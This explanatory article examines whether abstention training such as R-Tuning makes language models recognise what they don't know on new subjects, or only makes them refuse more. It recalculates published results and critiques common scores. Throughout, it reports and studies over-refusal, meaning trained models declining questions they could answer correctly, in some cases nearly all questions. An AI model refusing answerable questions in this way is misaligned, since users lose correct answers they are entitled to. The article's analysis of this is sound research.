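# Telling transferred abstention from blanket refusal in out-of-domain tests of language models

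## Abstention training and the claim that it generalizes

In research on language models, abstention means declining to answer a question, for example by saying "I don't know". Large language models will answer almost any question, and when they lack the relevant facts, their answers are often fluent but wrong. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. A model that declined exactly the questions it would otherwise get wrong would make no factual errors and lose no correct answers. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) use the word "abstention" more broadly in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, to include refusals of harmful requests and half-refusals, in which a model disclaims knowledge and then guesses. In tests of factual question answering, a model either answers or abstains, and "refusal" is another word for abstention.

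Either a separate program or the model itself can decide when to abstain. In selective answering, the model always produces an answer, and a separate program scores the model's confidence and withholds any answer that scores below a cutoff. In abstention training, developers fine-tune the model (train it further on a comparatively small set of examples) to say "I don't know" itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare the two methods and point out that an operator can move a cutoff at any time, while a model trained to abstain has one fixed tendency to refuse. This makes the trained model's behaviour on unfamiliar subjects important. Developers cannot write refusal examples for every subject that users will ask about, so the training is useful only as far as its effect carries over to subjects the examples don't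 cover.

### How R-Tuning works

R-Tuning (refusal-aware instruction tuning) is an early and widely used method. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue in *R-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to guess, because it shows the model correct answers to thousands of questions, including many that the model has no basis for answering. They therefore sort the questions before fine-tuning.

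The base model (the model before this training) answers every training question once. If its answer matches the reference answer, the question goes into a "certain" set, and if not, into an "uncertain" set. A free-text answer matches if the beginning of the output contains the reference answer, and a multiple-choice answer matches if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

The sorted questions then become training examples. In the main version, called padding, every example keeps its reference answer, followed by a question asking whether the model is sure and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. In a variant called replacement, one of 16 stock phrases, such as "The answer is unknown", replaces the reference answer in each uncertain example. Asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, a conventionally fine-tuned model answered New York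 (the correct answer is Miami), while the model trained by replacement answered that it is not known.

Padding teaches the model correct answers even to questions it had failed, and at test time it yields both an answer and a statement of whether the model is sure of it. Replacement yields either an answer or a refusal, so when the model refuses, nobody sees what it would have answered. The fine-tuning is standard. The model makes a single pass over the data and learns to predict the answer and the expression of certainty. Zhang, Diao and colleagues applied it to OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which at 3 to 13 billion parameters are small by 2026 standards.

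They also tried sorting the questions without reference answers. The base model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers becomes the uncertain set. This fixes the share of "unsure" examples at 50 percent, regardless of how much the model knows.

Later methods changed the sorting or dropped it. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, also sampled ten answers per question, but by default they marked a question as known only if all ten were correct. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and receives a score for each, does not require a sorted set. One such method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. R-Tuning remains in use as a baseline, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran it as one of their three trained baselines in October 2026.

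### The meta-skill claim

A model can do well on familiar material by using a shortcut. If most training questions about birthplaces end in "I am unsure", the model can learn to express uncertainty about all birthplace questions, even those it could answer correctly. Testing on material absent from the training guards against this, and Zhang, Diao and colleagues ran two kinds of such tests.

One kind of out-of-domain test held out part of a dataset. ParaRel consists of short factual questions in 31 domains, such as which country someone is a citizen of or where a company has its headquarters. The models were trained on 5,575 questions from the first 15 domains, then tested on 5,584 other questions from those domains and 13,974 from the remaining 16. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was split similarly into 2,448 training questions, 2,439 test questions from the same subjects and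 9,155 from held-out subjects.

For the other kind, they trained on a mix of five datasets: ParaRel, MMLU, HotpotQA (questions that require combining information from several documents), and WiCE and FEVER (judging whether evidence supports a claim). They tested on a sixth, the 10,000 question-answering items of HaluEval.

The main measure in the held-out tests was accuracy on the questions that the tuned model chose to answer. On held-out ParaRel domains, LLaMA-13B trained by replacement answered 30 percent of the questions and got 76.1 percent of those right. The conventionally fine-tuned model got 41.8 percent of all the questions right. On held-out MMLU subjects, the accuracies were 67.3 and 51.2 percent. The smallest model gained almost nothing on MMLU, with 24.6 percent against 23.9. On HaluEval, models trained by padding had somewhat higher average precision, which measures how well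 right answers are ranked above wrong ones.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill", an ability that does not depend on any one task. They also concluded that it improves with training on several datasets and generalizes to unseen tasks.

HaluEval resembles HotpotQA more than "unseen" suggests, since both supply a supporting passage with each question. The accuracy comparison is also between a model that chose which questions to answer and one that had to answer them all. Still, Cheng and colleagues likewise reported that refusal carries over, after training on trivia questions and testing on real Google queries and questions about artificial entities. Wen and colleagues list the matter as one on which researchers disagree, and cite a contrary result by Feng and colleagues, in which this kind of tuning struggled to generalize across domains and models.

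### Known, unknown and unanswerable questions

Judging the claim requires a way to decide which questions a model should refuse. The usual method is to look at the model's forced answer, which it gives when told to answer and not allowed to abstain. A question counts as known for that model if the forced answer is correct, and as unknown if it is incorrect.

The label "known" in this sense can be a poor guide to what a model has stored. Before any tuning, OpenLLaMA-3B scored 21 percent on MMLU questions from the training subjects and 25 percent on the held-out ones. Random guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so most of the correct answers that led R-Tuning to label questions as certain for this model were probably lucky guesses. Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on how the question is worded. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), another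 survey, separates facts that a model produces under every phrasing tried from facts that it produces only under some, and a single forced answer does not distinguish them.

Whether a question is labeled known or unknown depends on the model. The same question about a minor politician can be labeled known for a large model and unknown for a small one, and Cheng and colleagues found that larger models in the same family had fewer unknown questions. They also tested the effect of training a model on another model's labels. Llama-2-7b-chat, trained on labels from its own answers, answered 28.6 percent of all test questions correctly and wrongly refused another 19.2 percent. With labels from a Mistral model, those shares were 18.4 and 27.7 percent, and with labels from a Baichuan model, they were 8.9 and 36.4 percent. Part of the decline is probably due to the large number of questions marked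 for refusal in the borrowed training sets, because a model trained on more refusals refuses more.

Labels can go out of date even for one model, because fine-tuning can change its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that labels of this kind are specific to the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) that produced them. A fine-tuned model may be able to answer a question that was labeled unknown for the base model.

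An unanswerable question is a different thing: it has no correct answer for anyone. One test set asks why mice can catch cats; another asks about the lifespan of an animal that does not exist. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of test sets, lists six situations that call for abstention:

- nobody has established an answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
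- the answer depends on personal viewpoint;
- the context lacks a necessary detail;
- the user's intention is unclear.

These are properties of the question, so the label holds for every model. The exception is when the answer has changed since training, because the label then depends on the model's training date.

The distinction changes how a refusal scores. In Wen and colleagues' scheme, human annotators mark which questions call for abstention, and refusing any other question counts as over-abstention. If the annotators mark only unanswerable questions, a model loses a point for refusing an answerable question it would have got wrong, even though that refusal is correct by the forced-answer definition. This problem applies to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), whose trained model gives the same "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and to solvable problems beyond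 its ability, such as very hard mathematics.

There is also good evidence that recognizing a faulty question and recognizing one's own limits are separate abilities. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models whether they had abstained because of a fault in the question or a limit in their own capabilities. On knowledge questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 out of 100 at identifying faulty questions and 29 at identifying its own limits.

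Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found a matching split in the signals from five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. The probability a model assigned to its own answer separated right answers from wrong ones, but barely separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations told answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly on one benchmark, but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that saw only the words of the questions did nearly as well at spotting unanswerable ones, so much of that near-perfect score could be achieved from wording alone. A model can therefore be good at refusing odd-sounding questions and poor at noticing ordinary gaps in its knowledge. This makes R-Tuning's refusal of nearly all questions in three unanswerable sets weak evidence about how it handles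 answerable questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a tuned model faces 100 answerable questions. Forced to answer them all, it would get 60 right and 40 wrong. Free to abstain, it refuses half, and whenever it does answer, it gives the same answer as under force. Each question then has one of four outcomes (the numbers are invented):

| | Answered | Refused | Total |
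|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Unknown | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The basic measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | known questions ÷ all questions | 60/100 = 60% |
| Coverage | answered questions ÷ all questions | 50/100 = 50% |
| Selective accuracy | correct answers ÷ answered questions | 45/50 = 90% |
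| Correct refusal rate | refused unknown questions ÷ unknown questions | 35/40 = 87.5% |
| False refusal rate | refused known questions ÷ known questions | 15/60 = 25% |

The overall refusal rate is one minus coverage, and the selective risk, here 10 percent, is one minus selective accuracy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes coverage and selective risk as standard complementary measures and notes that the risk is undefined for a model that never answers. A test set is harder for a given model when the model's base accuracy on it is lower.

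The correct refusal rate is the share of unknown questions that the model refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of known questions that it refuses. The model's refusals do not change either denominator, and neither rate depends on the mix of known and unknown questions in the test set. An evaluator cannot compute these rates from a published refusal rate and selective accuracy alone, because each refused question also needs a forced answer to show whether the model knew it.

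The gap between the refusal rates of 87.5 and 25 percent is a sign of discrimination, which is how well refusals separate unknown from known questions. A model that refused 50 of the same questions at random would on average refuse 30 known and 20 unknown ones, or half of each group. Its selective accuracy would then be 60 percent, the same as its base accuracy.

Discrimination is how well a model's refusals separate unknown from known questions. It differs from the refusal threshold, which is how much doubt it takes for the model to refuse. Lowering the threshold raises the refusal rate on both known and unknown questions. When a model refuses more without discriminating better, the change is blanket refusal. Abstention transfer is discrimination that persists in an out-of-domain test, which uses subjects, datasets or question types that the abstention training did not include.

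Suppose researchers tune a model on history and geography, then give it 100 chemistry questions, and its refusals rise from 5 to 50. The model could have refused 35 questions it doesn't know and 15 it does, as in the table, or 20 and 30, as in the coin toss. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model recognized what it doesn't know.

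## Why refusals can rise without better judgment

If a trained model refuses more questions on unfamiliar subjects, that alone doesn't show that abstention has transferred. The extra refusals may fall on questions the model knows. Even if the model refuses the questions it doesn't know, it may be unable to tell them from the ones it does, since a model that refuses everything also refuses all its unknown questions.

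Researchers measure a rise in refusals in two ways. Some compare a model before and after abstention training on the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the change. Others compare one trained model's refusals on two test sets, where the rise can be due to harder questions in one set.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to say it doesn't know and to state what information is missing. On questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition that did not appear in the training, the trained model refused more of the unanswerable questions, while its accuracy on the answerable ones hardly changed. The paper takes this as a sign that the abstention policy transfers. The steady accuracy makes this better evidence than a refusal rate alone, because many new false refusals would normally have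 lowered accuracy. But the result concerns unanswerable questions, and recognizing those is a separate ability from noticing gaps in one's own knowledge.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had rewarded for saying "I don't know" when it couldn't solve a problem. The model abstained on 6.2 percent of GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and on 16.5 percent of MATH, a set of harder competition problems. MATH contains many more problems that the model can't solve, which alone could raise the refusal rate, so the increase isn't necessarily a sign that the model is aware of its own limits.

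### The refusal-rate formula

Every refused question is either known or unknown. Measured as shares of the whole test set, the refused known questions equal the base accuracy times the false refusal rate, and the refused unknown questions equal the remaining share times the correct refusal rate. Adding the two gives:

refusal rate = base accuracy × false refusal rate + (1 − base accuracy) × correct refusal rate

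The invented model refused 15 of its 60 known questions and 35 of its 40 unknown ones, so its overall refusal rate is 0.60 × 25% + 0.40 × 87.5% = 50%, which matches the direct count of 50 refusals in 100 questions.

A model might refuse 10 percent of known questions and 80 percent of unknown ones, whatever the subject. On a test set with a base accuracy of 70 percent, it refuses 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 80% = 31% of the questions. On a harder set with a base accuracy of 30 percent, it refuses 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 80% = 59%. The refusal rate almost doubles, even though the model is equally good at separating known from unknown questions on both sets.

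A rearrangement of the formula makes the effect of difficulty easier to see:

refusal rate = false refusal rate + (1 − base accuracy) × (correct refusal rate − false refusal rate)

If a model's refusal rates on known and unknown questions stay fixed, raising the share of unknown questions raises its overall refusal rate in proportion to the gap between the two rates. Here the gap is 70 percentage points, so raising that share by 40 points raises the overall rate by 0.40 × 70 = 28 points.

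If the gap is zero, difficulty does not affect the refusal rate. A model that refuses 59 percent of questions at random refuses 59 percent of both known and unknown questions, whether the set is easy or hard. On the harder set above, it refuses as often as the model with good judgment, but its answers are much less accurate. Out of 100 questions, the model with good judgment answers 27 known and 14 unknown ones, for a selective accuracy of 66 percent. The random refuser's selective accuracy is 30 percent, the same as the base accuracy.

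Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the share of people who test positive from the prevalence of a disease, the test's sensitivity (the share of cases it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). If we treat unknown questions as the disease and refusals as positive results, sensitivity is the correct refusal rate and specificity is one minus the false refusal rate. They point out that a test equally likely to come back positive for sick and healthy people gives the same positive rate at any prevalence. Similarly, the rate of random refusal doesn't depend on how difficult the questions are.

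The estimator in their title solves the equation for prevalence, given the positive rate. This requires the sensitivity and specificity from the validation study to hold in the new population. Explaining a higher refusal rate by a larger number of unknown questions requires the same assumption about the two refusal rates. But an out-of-domain test is supposed to check whether those rates hold on new subjects.

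### Three causes of a rise

Difficulty is one of three things that can raise the refusal rate. The others are a lower refusal threshold and a change in discrimination. In these invented cases, each of the three takes the same model from 31 to 59 percent:

| | Base accuracy | Known questions refused | Unknown questions refused | All questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 10% | 80% | 31% |
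| Harder questions | 30% | 10% | 80% | 59% |
| Lower threshold | 70% | 43% | 97% | 59% |
| Weaker discrimination | 70% | 50% | 80% | 59% |

A lower threshold for refusing raises the refusal rate on both known and unknown questions. Weaker discrimination can make a model less confident on known questions, perhaps because their subject is unfamiliar, so it refuses more of them even at the same threshold. A model that refuses at random does not discriminate between known and unknown questions or respond to difficulty, so only a lower threshold can raise its refusal rate.

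Better discrimination can also raise refusals, but only up to a point. If the model in the table learned to refuse every unknown question and still refused 10 percent of the known ones, its refusal rate would be 37 percent. A rate of 59 percent on a set with 30 percent unknown questions means that the model refused at least 29 known questions for every 100 in the set. An evaluator can calculate this minimum by subtracting the unknown share from the refusal rate, without forcing the model to answer the questions it refused.

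The increase in refusals from GSM8K to MATH could come from difficulty alone. A model that refused 2 percent of the problems it could solve and 32 percent of those it couldn't would refuse about 6 percent of GSM8K if it could solve 87 percent of it, and about 16 percent of MATH if it could solve 52 percent. These rates also reproduce the trained model's accuracy on the problems it answered, which was 91 percent on GSM8K and 61 percent on MATH. The increase is evidence against random refusal at one fixed rate. But a model could also produce it by recognizing which problems look hard, then refusing a random 6.2 percent of the easy-looking ones and 16.5 percent of the hard-looking ones, which is a much cruder skill than knowing which problems it will get wrong.

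A model can refuse more often because its threshold for refusing has dropped, without better judgment about which questions to refuse. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which nobody retrains the model or changes the questions. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models the same short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark under four prompts. The prompts differed in how strongly they urged caution and in how many of their ten worked examples ended in a refusal, from none to six. Across five models, the gap in refusal rate between the most and the least cautious run was on average about as large as the mean refusal rate. Accuracy on answered questions also improved, by about half its mean. The researchers' measure of discrimination, a rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing and its probability of being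 wrong, rose by only 7 percent of its mean.

That last average makes the result look a little better than it is, because it combines rises and falls. Changes for individual models ranged from −19 to +42 percent. The largest was in Gemma-3-12B, whose correlation was low to begin with. For the other four models, discrimination changed far less than the refusal rate.

In the same study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused nearly the same share of SimpleQA questions, 42 and 41 percent, but Flash showed better judgment about when to refuse. The correlation between refusing and being wrong was 0.30 for Flash and 0.12 for Flash-Lite, on a scale where zero means no relation.

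An even smaller change, adding one answer option, can greatly increase abstention. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as a third option to 1,000 true-or-false logic questions. Three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chose it for 34.5 percent of the questions on average, although every question had a definite answer. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described its choice of "Cerulean", another unrelated word, as a placeholder for uncertainty.

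When the researchers removed the option to abstain and asked the abandoned questions again, the models got about 66 percent right. This only partly supports Ling and colleagues' conclusion that the models could answer these questions and abstained anyway. Guessing would give 50 percent, so one would expect this score if the models could solve about a third of the questions and guessed at the rest. The models had also averaged 79 percent on the full set before the option was added, so the abandoned questions were harder than usual for them. The models tended to abstain on questions they found harder, but they also abstained on many that they could solve.

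The extra option drew at most 7.4 percent of responses on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Relabeling the true-or-false questions with letters made little difference, so the lettering was not the reason. Refusals can therefore change a lot when an out-of-domain test moves from one kind of task to another, even if the model knows the material about equally well.

Training can shift the threshold as well. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer using retrieved documents, tested models that developers had fine-tuned to abstain. Trust-Align 3B abstained on 89.3 percent of the questions that called for it, up from 35.7 percent for the model it was fine-tuned from. But it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on the answerable set fell from 49.1 to 22.7 percent. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such training moves models "along the trade-off rather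 than beyond it".

*DeclineCraft* also reports that the original model correctly answered 43.2 percent of the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B refused. Those 395 were 56.4 percent of the answerable questions, so there were about 700 in all, and the original model must have got about 57 percent of the other 305 right. Trust-Align 3B therefore tended to refuse the questions that the original model was worse at. But it refused about half of the questions that the original model had answered correctly and only 63 percent of those the original model had got wrong, which is poor separation for a model with a correct abstention rate of almost 90 percent.

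**Weaker discrimination.** Abstention training can also teach a model to refuse the wrong questions. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies two ways this happens when developers set each training question's target by whether the base model answered it correctly. First, two questions can be almost indistinguishable to the model but have opposite targets, an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other, because the base model happened to get only one right. Second, fine-tuning can teach the model a fact while the target for that question remains "I don't know", so the model learns to refuse a question it could now answer. Both produce false refusals, and there is no obvious reason why these would be limited to the training subjects.

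### Recalculating the R-Tuning results

Real test results usually involve more than one of these causes. The published figures for R-Tuning make it possible to separate them in part. Zhang and colleagues report three numbers for each model trained by replacement (the variant that gives either an answer or a refusal): the share of questions the trained model answered, the base model's accuracy on all the questions, and its accuracy on just those the trained model answered. Because the base model had to answer everything, its answers can stand in for forced answers, and its accuracy on the refused questions can be calculated from the three numbers.

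The table below shows the calculation for LLaMA-7B on ParaRel, the set of short factual questions from 31 domains. The first three rows are published figures and the rest are recalculations. All rows up to the refused unknown questions are percentages of the whole test set, except the base model's accuracy on answered questions.

| | Training domains | Held-out domains |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by the trained model | 44.11 | 28.07 |
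| Known to the base model (base accuracy) | 37.79 | 34.44 |
| Base model's accuracy on answered questions | 72.23% | 63.09% |
| Known and answered | 0.4411 × 72.23 = 31.86 | 0.2807 × 63.09 = 17.71 |
| Known and refused | 37.79 − 31.86 = 5.93 | 34.44 − 17.71 = 16.73 |
| All refused | 100 − 44.11 = 55.89 | 100 − 28.07 = 71.93 |
| Unknown and refused | 55.89 − 5.93 = 49.96 | 71.93 − 16.73 = 55.20 |
| **False refusal rate** | 5.93 ÷ 37.79 = 15.7% | 16.73 ÷ 34.44 = 48.6% |
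| **Correct refusal rate** | 49.96 ÷ 62.21 = 80.3% | 55.20 ÷ 65.56 = 84.2% |

Refusals rose by 16 points from the training domains to the held-out ones. The correct refusal rate rose by only 4 points, and the false refusal rate tripled. On the held-out domains, the trained model refused almost half of the questions that the base model had answered correctly.

Demographers have a standard way to divide up a change like this. Evelyn Kitagawa's method, which *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* describes, splits the difference between two overall rates into a part due to the composition of the groups and a part due to the rates within them. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* uses it to separate the effect of changes in mothers' ages and in multiple births from changes in the risk for each kind of birth. Applied to refusals, with each factor averaged over the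 two test sets, the method gives three terms:

- More unknown questions: 3.35 points × an average gap of 0.50 between the two refusal rates = 1.7 points.
- More false refusals: 32.9 points × an average base accuracy of 0.36 = 11.9 points.
- More correct refusals: 3.9 points × an average unknown share of 0.64 = 2.5 points.

The harder mix of questions accounts for 2.2 points of the 16-point rise if refusal rates are held fixed at their training-domain values, and 1.2 points if they are held at their held-out-domain values. Either way, most of the rise comes from refusals of questions that the base model could answer.

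If LLaMA-7B had still refused 15.7 percent of known questions and 80.3 percent of unknown ones, an overall refusal rate of 71.9 percent would mean that only 13 percent of the held-out questions were known. In fact, 34 percent were known, so at least one of the two refusal rates must have risen.

A lower threshold probably can't explain all of this. Suppose the model had judged the held-out questions as well as it judged those from the training domains, and had then refused a random 39 percent of the questions it would otherwise have answered. Its false refusal rate would have risen to the observed 48.6 percent, but its correct refusal rate would have reached 88 percent rather than the actual 84. A model that only became more cautious should have done better than this, because it would have refused its most doubtful answers first. The model's discrimination must therefore have weakened too.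 One possible reason is that it had partly learned which kinds of question it tended to fail in the training domains, which didn't help with new kinds.

The abstention skill partly transferred to the held-out domains. The base model was right on 63 percent of the questions that the trained model answered and on 23 percent of those that it refused. If the refusals had been random, both figures would have been about 34 percent. But the trained model also became much more inclined to refuse questions it knew, and the 16-point rise in refusals mainly reflects this change.

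These results depend on a single answer per question from the base model. The held-out set has almost 14,000 questions, so sampling error is small, but lucky guesses are a problem. A model asked for Joseph Conombo's native language might guess French, the reference answer, from the name alone. If such questions are more common in the held-out domains, some of the apparent false refusals there were reasonable. The labels are also based on the base model's answers, some of which changed with fine-tuning. The trained model got 69.5 percent right on the held-out questions it answered, against the base model's 63.1. Neither problem looks large enough to explain a tripling of false refusals, although the published figures don't rule it out.

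### The other R-Tuning models

The same calculation works for all three models on both datasets. Each cell shows the figure for the training domains or subjects, followed by an arrow and the figure for the held-out ones.

| Dataset and model | Base accuracy (%) | All questions refused (%) | Unknown refused (%) | Known refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, OpenLLaMA-3B | 36 → 30 | 55 → 59 | 80 → 69 | 12 → 37 |
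| ParaRel, LLaMA-7B | 38 → 34 | 56 → 72 | 80 → 84 | 16 → 49 |
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 42 → 34 | 56 → 70 | 84 → 86 | 17 → 40 |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 21 → 25 | 94 → 98 | 94 → 98 | 95 → 97 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 27 → 31 | 90 → 87 | 92 → 89 | 85 → 82 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 41 → 48 | 57 → 52 | 68 → 65 | 43 → 37 |

OpenLLaMA-3B on ParaRel is the clearest case of refusals rising while judgment worsened. The model refused 4 percentage points more of the held-out questions overall, but it refused fewer of the unknown ones, and the share of known questions it refused tripled. Both kinds of error became more common, which a change in threshold alone cannot cause.

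By contrast, LLaMA-13B refused less often on the held-out subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, because those subjects were easier for it. The gap between its refusal rates on unknown and known questions grew from 25 to 29 points, so it told the two apart at least as well on the new subjects as on the old ones. Measuring transfer by a rise in refusals would make this result look like a failure.

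The trained OpenLLaMA-3B refused 97.6 percent of the held-out MMLU questions, the highest refusal rate in the table. The base model got 27.3 percent right on the questions the trained model answered and 25.4 percent right on those it refused. The trained model answered only about 220 questions, so this 2-point difference could easily be chance. Its false refusal rate of 97 percent is not as bad as it looks, because a model should refuse when it can only guess, and the base model was probably guessing on most of this exam.

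A model that had learned to refuse all multiple-choice questions would have produced the same result. OpenLLaMA-3B got only about one question in five right on the training subjects. If the training questions were similar, roughly four in five of its training examples ended in a refusal, so it could easily have learned to refuse everything. A test on material the model hardly knows can't distinguish blanket refusal from awareness of ignorance. A test made up entirely of unanswerable questions can't either, because the base accuracy is zero and the false refusal rate drops out of the formula. OpenLLaMA-3B trained by replacement refused between 98.3 and 99.9 percent of the questions in three such sets, which is about the rate expected of a model that refuses 98 percent of all questions.

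## What single scores hide

Most studies of abstention also report a score that combines right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and the choice of score can decide which model looks better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, and another that answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. The first model has the better hallucination rate, because it gives wrong answers to 0.05 percent of all questions, compared with 8 percent for the second. But the second has the better accuracy, because it answers 72 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 4.95 percent for the first.

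Neither score shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain. The second might also reach 99 percent accuracy if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about. The first could even have refused at random, if it would get 99 percent of all the questions right when forced to answer them. But if it knew only the 4.95 percent that it answered correctly, its refusals were almost perfect.

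### How each score counts an abstention

In these formulas, c, e and r are the shares of all questions that a model answers correctly, answers wrongly and refuses, so c + e + r = 1. The last column gives the value of an abstention on a scale where an error is worth 0 and a correct answer 1. For the ratios, this value depends on the model's other results. It describes the effect of changing a single answer in a large test.

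| Score | Formula | Value of an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | c | 0 |
| Refusal rate | r | Not on this scale: right and wrong answers count the same |
| Selective accuracy | c ÷ (c + e) | The model's own selective accuracy |
| Hallucination rate, version 1 | e | 1 |
| Hallucination rate, version 2 | e ÷ (e + r) | More than 1 |
| SimpleQA F-score | 2c ÷ (2 − r) | Half the model's own F-score |
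| Accuracy minus error rate | c − e | 0.5 |

The invented model, with 60 known and 40 unknown questions, shows how refusals affect the scores. It can answer every question, refuse half at random, refuse half that are mostly unknown (35 unknown and 15 known), or refuse every question.

| Score | Answers all | Refuses half at random | Refuses half with judgment | Refuses all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
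| Overall accuracy | 60% | 30% | 45% | 0% |
| Refusal rate | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Selective accuracy | 60% | 60% | 90% | undefined |
| Hallucination rate, version 1 | 40% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Hallucination rate, version 2 | 100% | 29% | 9% | 0% |
| SimpleQA F-score | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Accuracy minus error rate | 20 | 10 | 40 | 0 |

Overall accuracy falls whenever a model refuses a question it knows the answer to, and doesn't rise when it refuses one it doesn't, so guessing instead of refusing never lowers the score. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that this is true of four of the most widely used benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Overall accuracy can therefore fall after abstention training without the model knowing any less.

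Both versions of the hallucination rate have the opposite fault. Withholding answers at random lowers the first version "without improving a single decision", as Zhang, Wang and colleagues put it. The second version, which divides errors by all the questions the model did not answer correctly, falls much further, from 100 to 29 percent in the example. It falls even when a model refuses a question it would have got right, because the refusal increases the denominator without changing the number of errors. If the model that answers everything refused one of the 60 questions it knows, its rate would fall from 100 to 97.6 percent.

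Pan and colleagues list the SimpleQA F-score as the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and selective accuracy. They found that it shifts considerably under more cautious prompts. Random refusal lowers the score, which is a point in its favour. But the model with good judgment scores 60 percent, the same as the model that never abstains, because under this formula the 15 correct answers it lost offset the 35 errors it avoided.

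Accuracy minus error rate does give the model with good judgment the highest score. Random refusal pulls this score toward zero, which lowers it here because the model knows more than half of the questions. On a harder set with 30 known questions and 70 unknown ones, answering everything would score −40, refusing half at random −20 and refusing everything 0. Out-of-domain sets are often harder, so a model can raise its score on them by answering fewer questions.

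Selective accuracy is the only score in the table that random refusal doesn't change on average, though it becomes less precise with fewer answers. If a model's selective accuracy is higher than its forced accuracy on the same questions, and its answers are otherwise the same, its refusals separate known from unknown questions to some extent. The score doesn't show how many correct answers the model withheld, and making the model refuse more readily will usually raise the score without improving discrimination. Selective accuracy also depends on difficulty. A model that refuses 10 percent of known questions and 80 percent of unknown ones has a selective accuracy of 91 percent when 70 percent of the questions are known, and 66 percent when 30 percent are. A drop of that size on new subjects could look like a failure of transfer even though neither refusal rate had changed.

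### Tests with only unanswerable questions

When no question has a correct answer, c is zero and a model loses nothing by refusing. Overall accuracy is zero for every model, and any score that still varies depends only on the refusal rate. Both hallucination rates equal one minus the refusal rate, and accuracy minus error rate equals the refusal rate minus one.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested R-Tuning on three such sets: 2,365 questions from FalseQA that contradict common sense, 2,078 from NEC about invented things, and the 1,032 unanswerable questions in SelfAware. Models trained by padding refused between 87 and 99 percent of them. The original models refused between 2 and 28 percent and the conventionally fine-tuned ones between 1 and 35 percent, even though the prompt told both that they could refuse. The training clearly changed how the models responded to these questions, but a model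 that refused every question would have scored 100 percent on all three sets.

The researchers left out SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions. If they had included them and counted refusing any of them as wrong, a model that always refuses would have made the right choice on 1,032 of 3,369 questions, or 31 percent. These small models would not have known the answers to some of the answerable questions, so the researchers would also have needed forced answers to measure false refusals.

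The replacement version of R-Tuning refused more often than the padding version in all nine combinations of model and test set. This could mean that it was better at recognizing faulty questions, or only that it was more likely to refuse any question.

### AA-Omniscience

Some public rankings of current models have the same weakness. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of factual recall, published by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis and designed to penalize guessing. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models work without web search or other tools, and are told to answer only if confident and to prefer abstaining to giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

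The benchmark's main score is accuracy minus error rate, calculated as 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions, and ranges from −100 to 100. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. This is the same as version 2 in the tables above, except that the denominator also includes partially correct answers.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the version launched in October 2026, calls the main score the Net Score and keeps both definitions. Before the release of GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, each score had a different leader:

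| Score | Leading model | Leader's result | A model that always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 0 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 0% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 0% |

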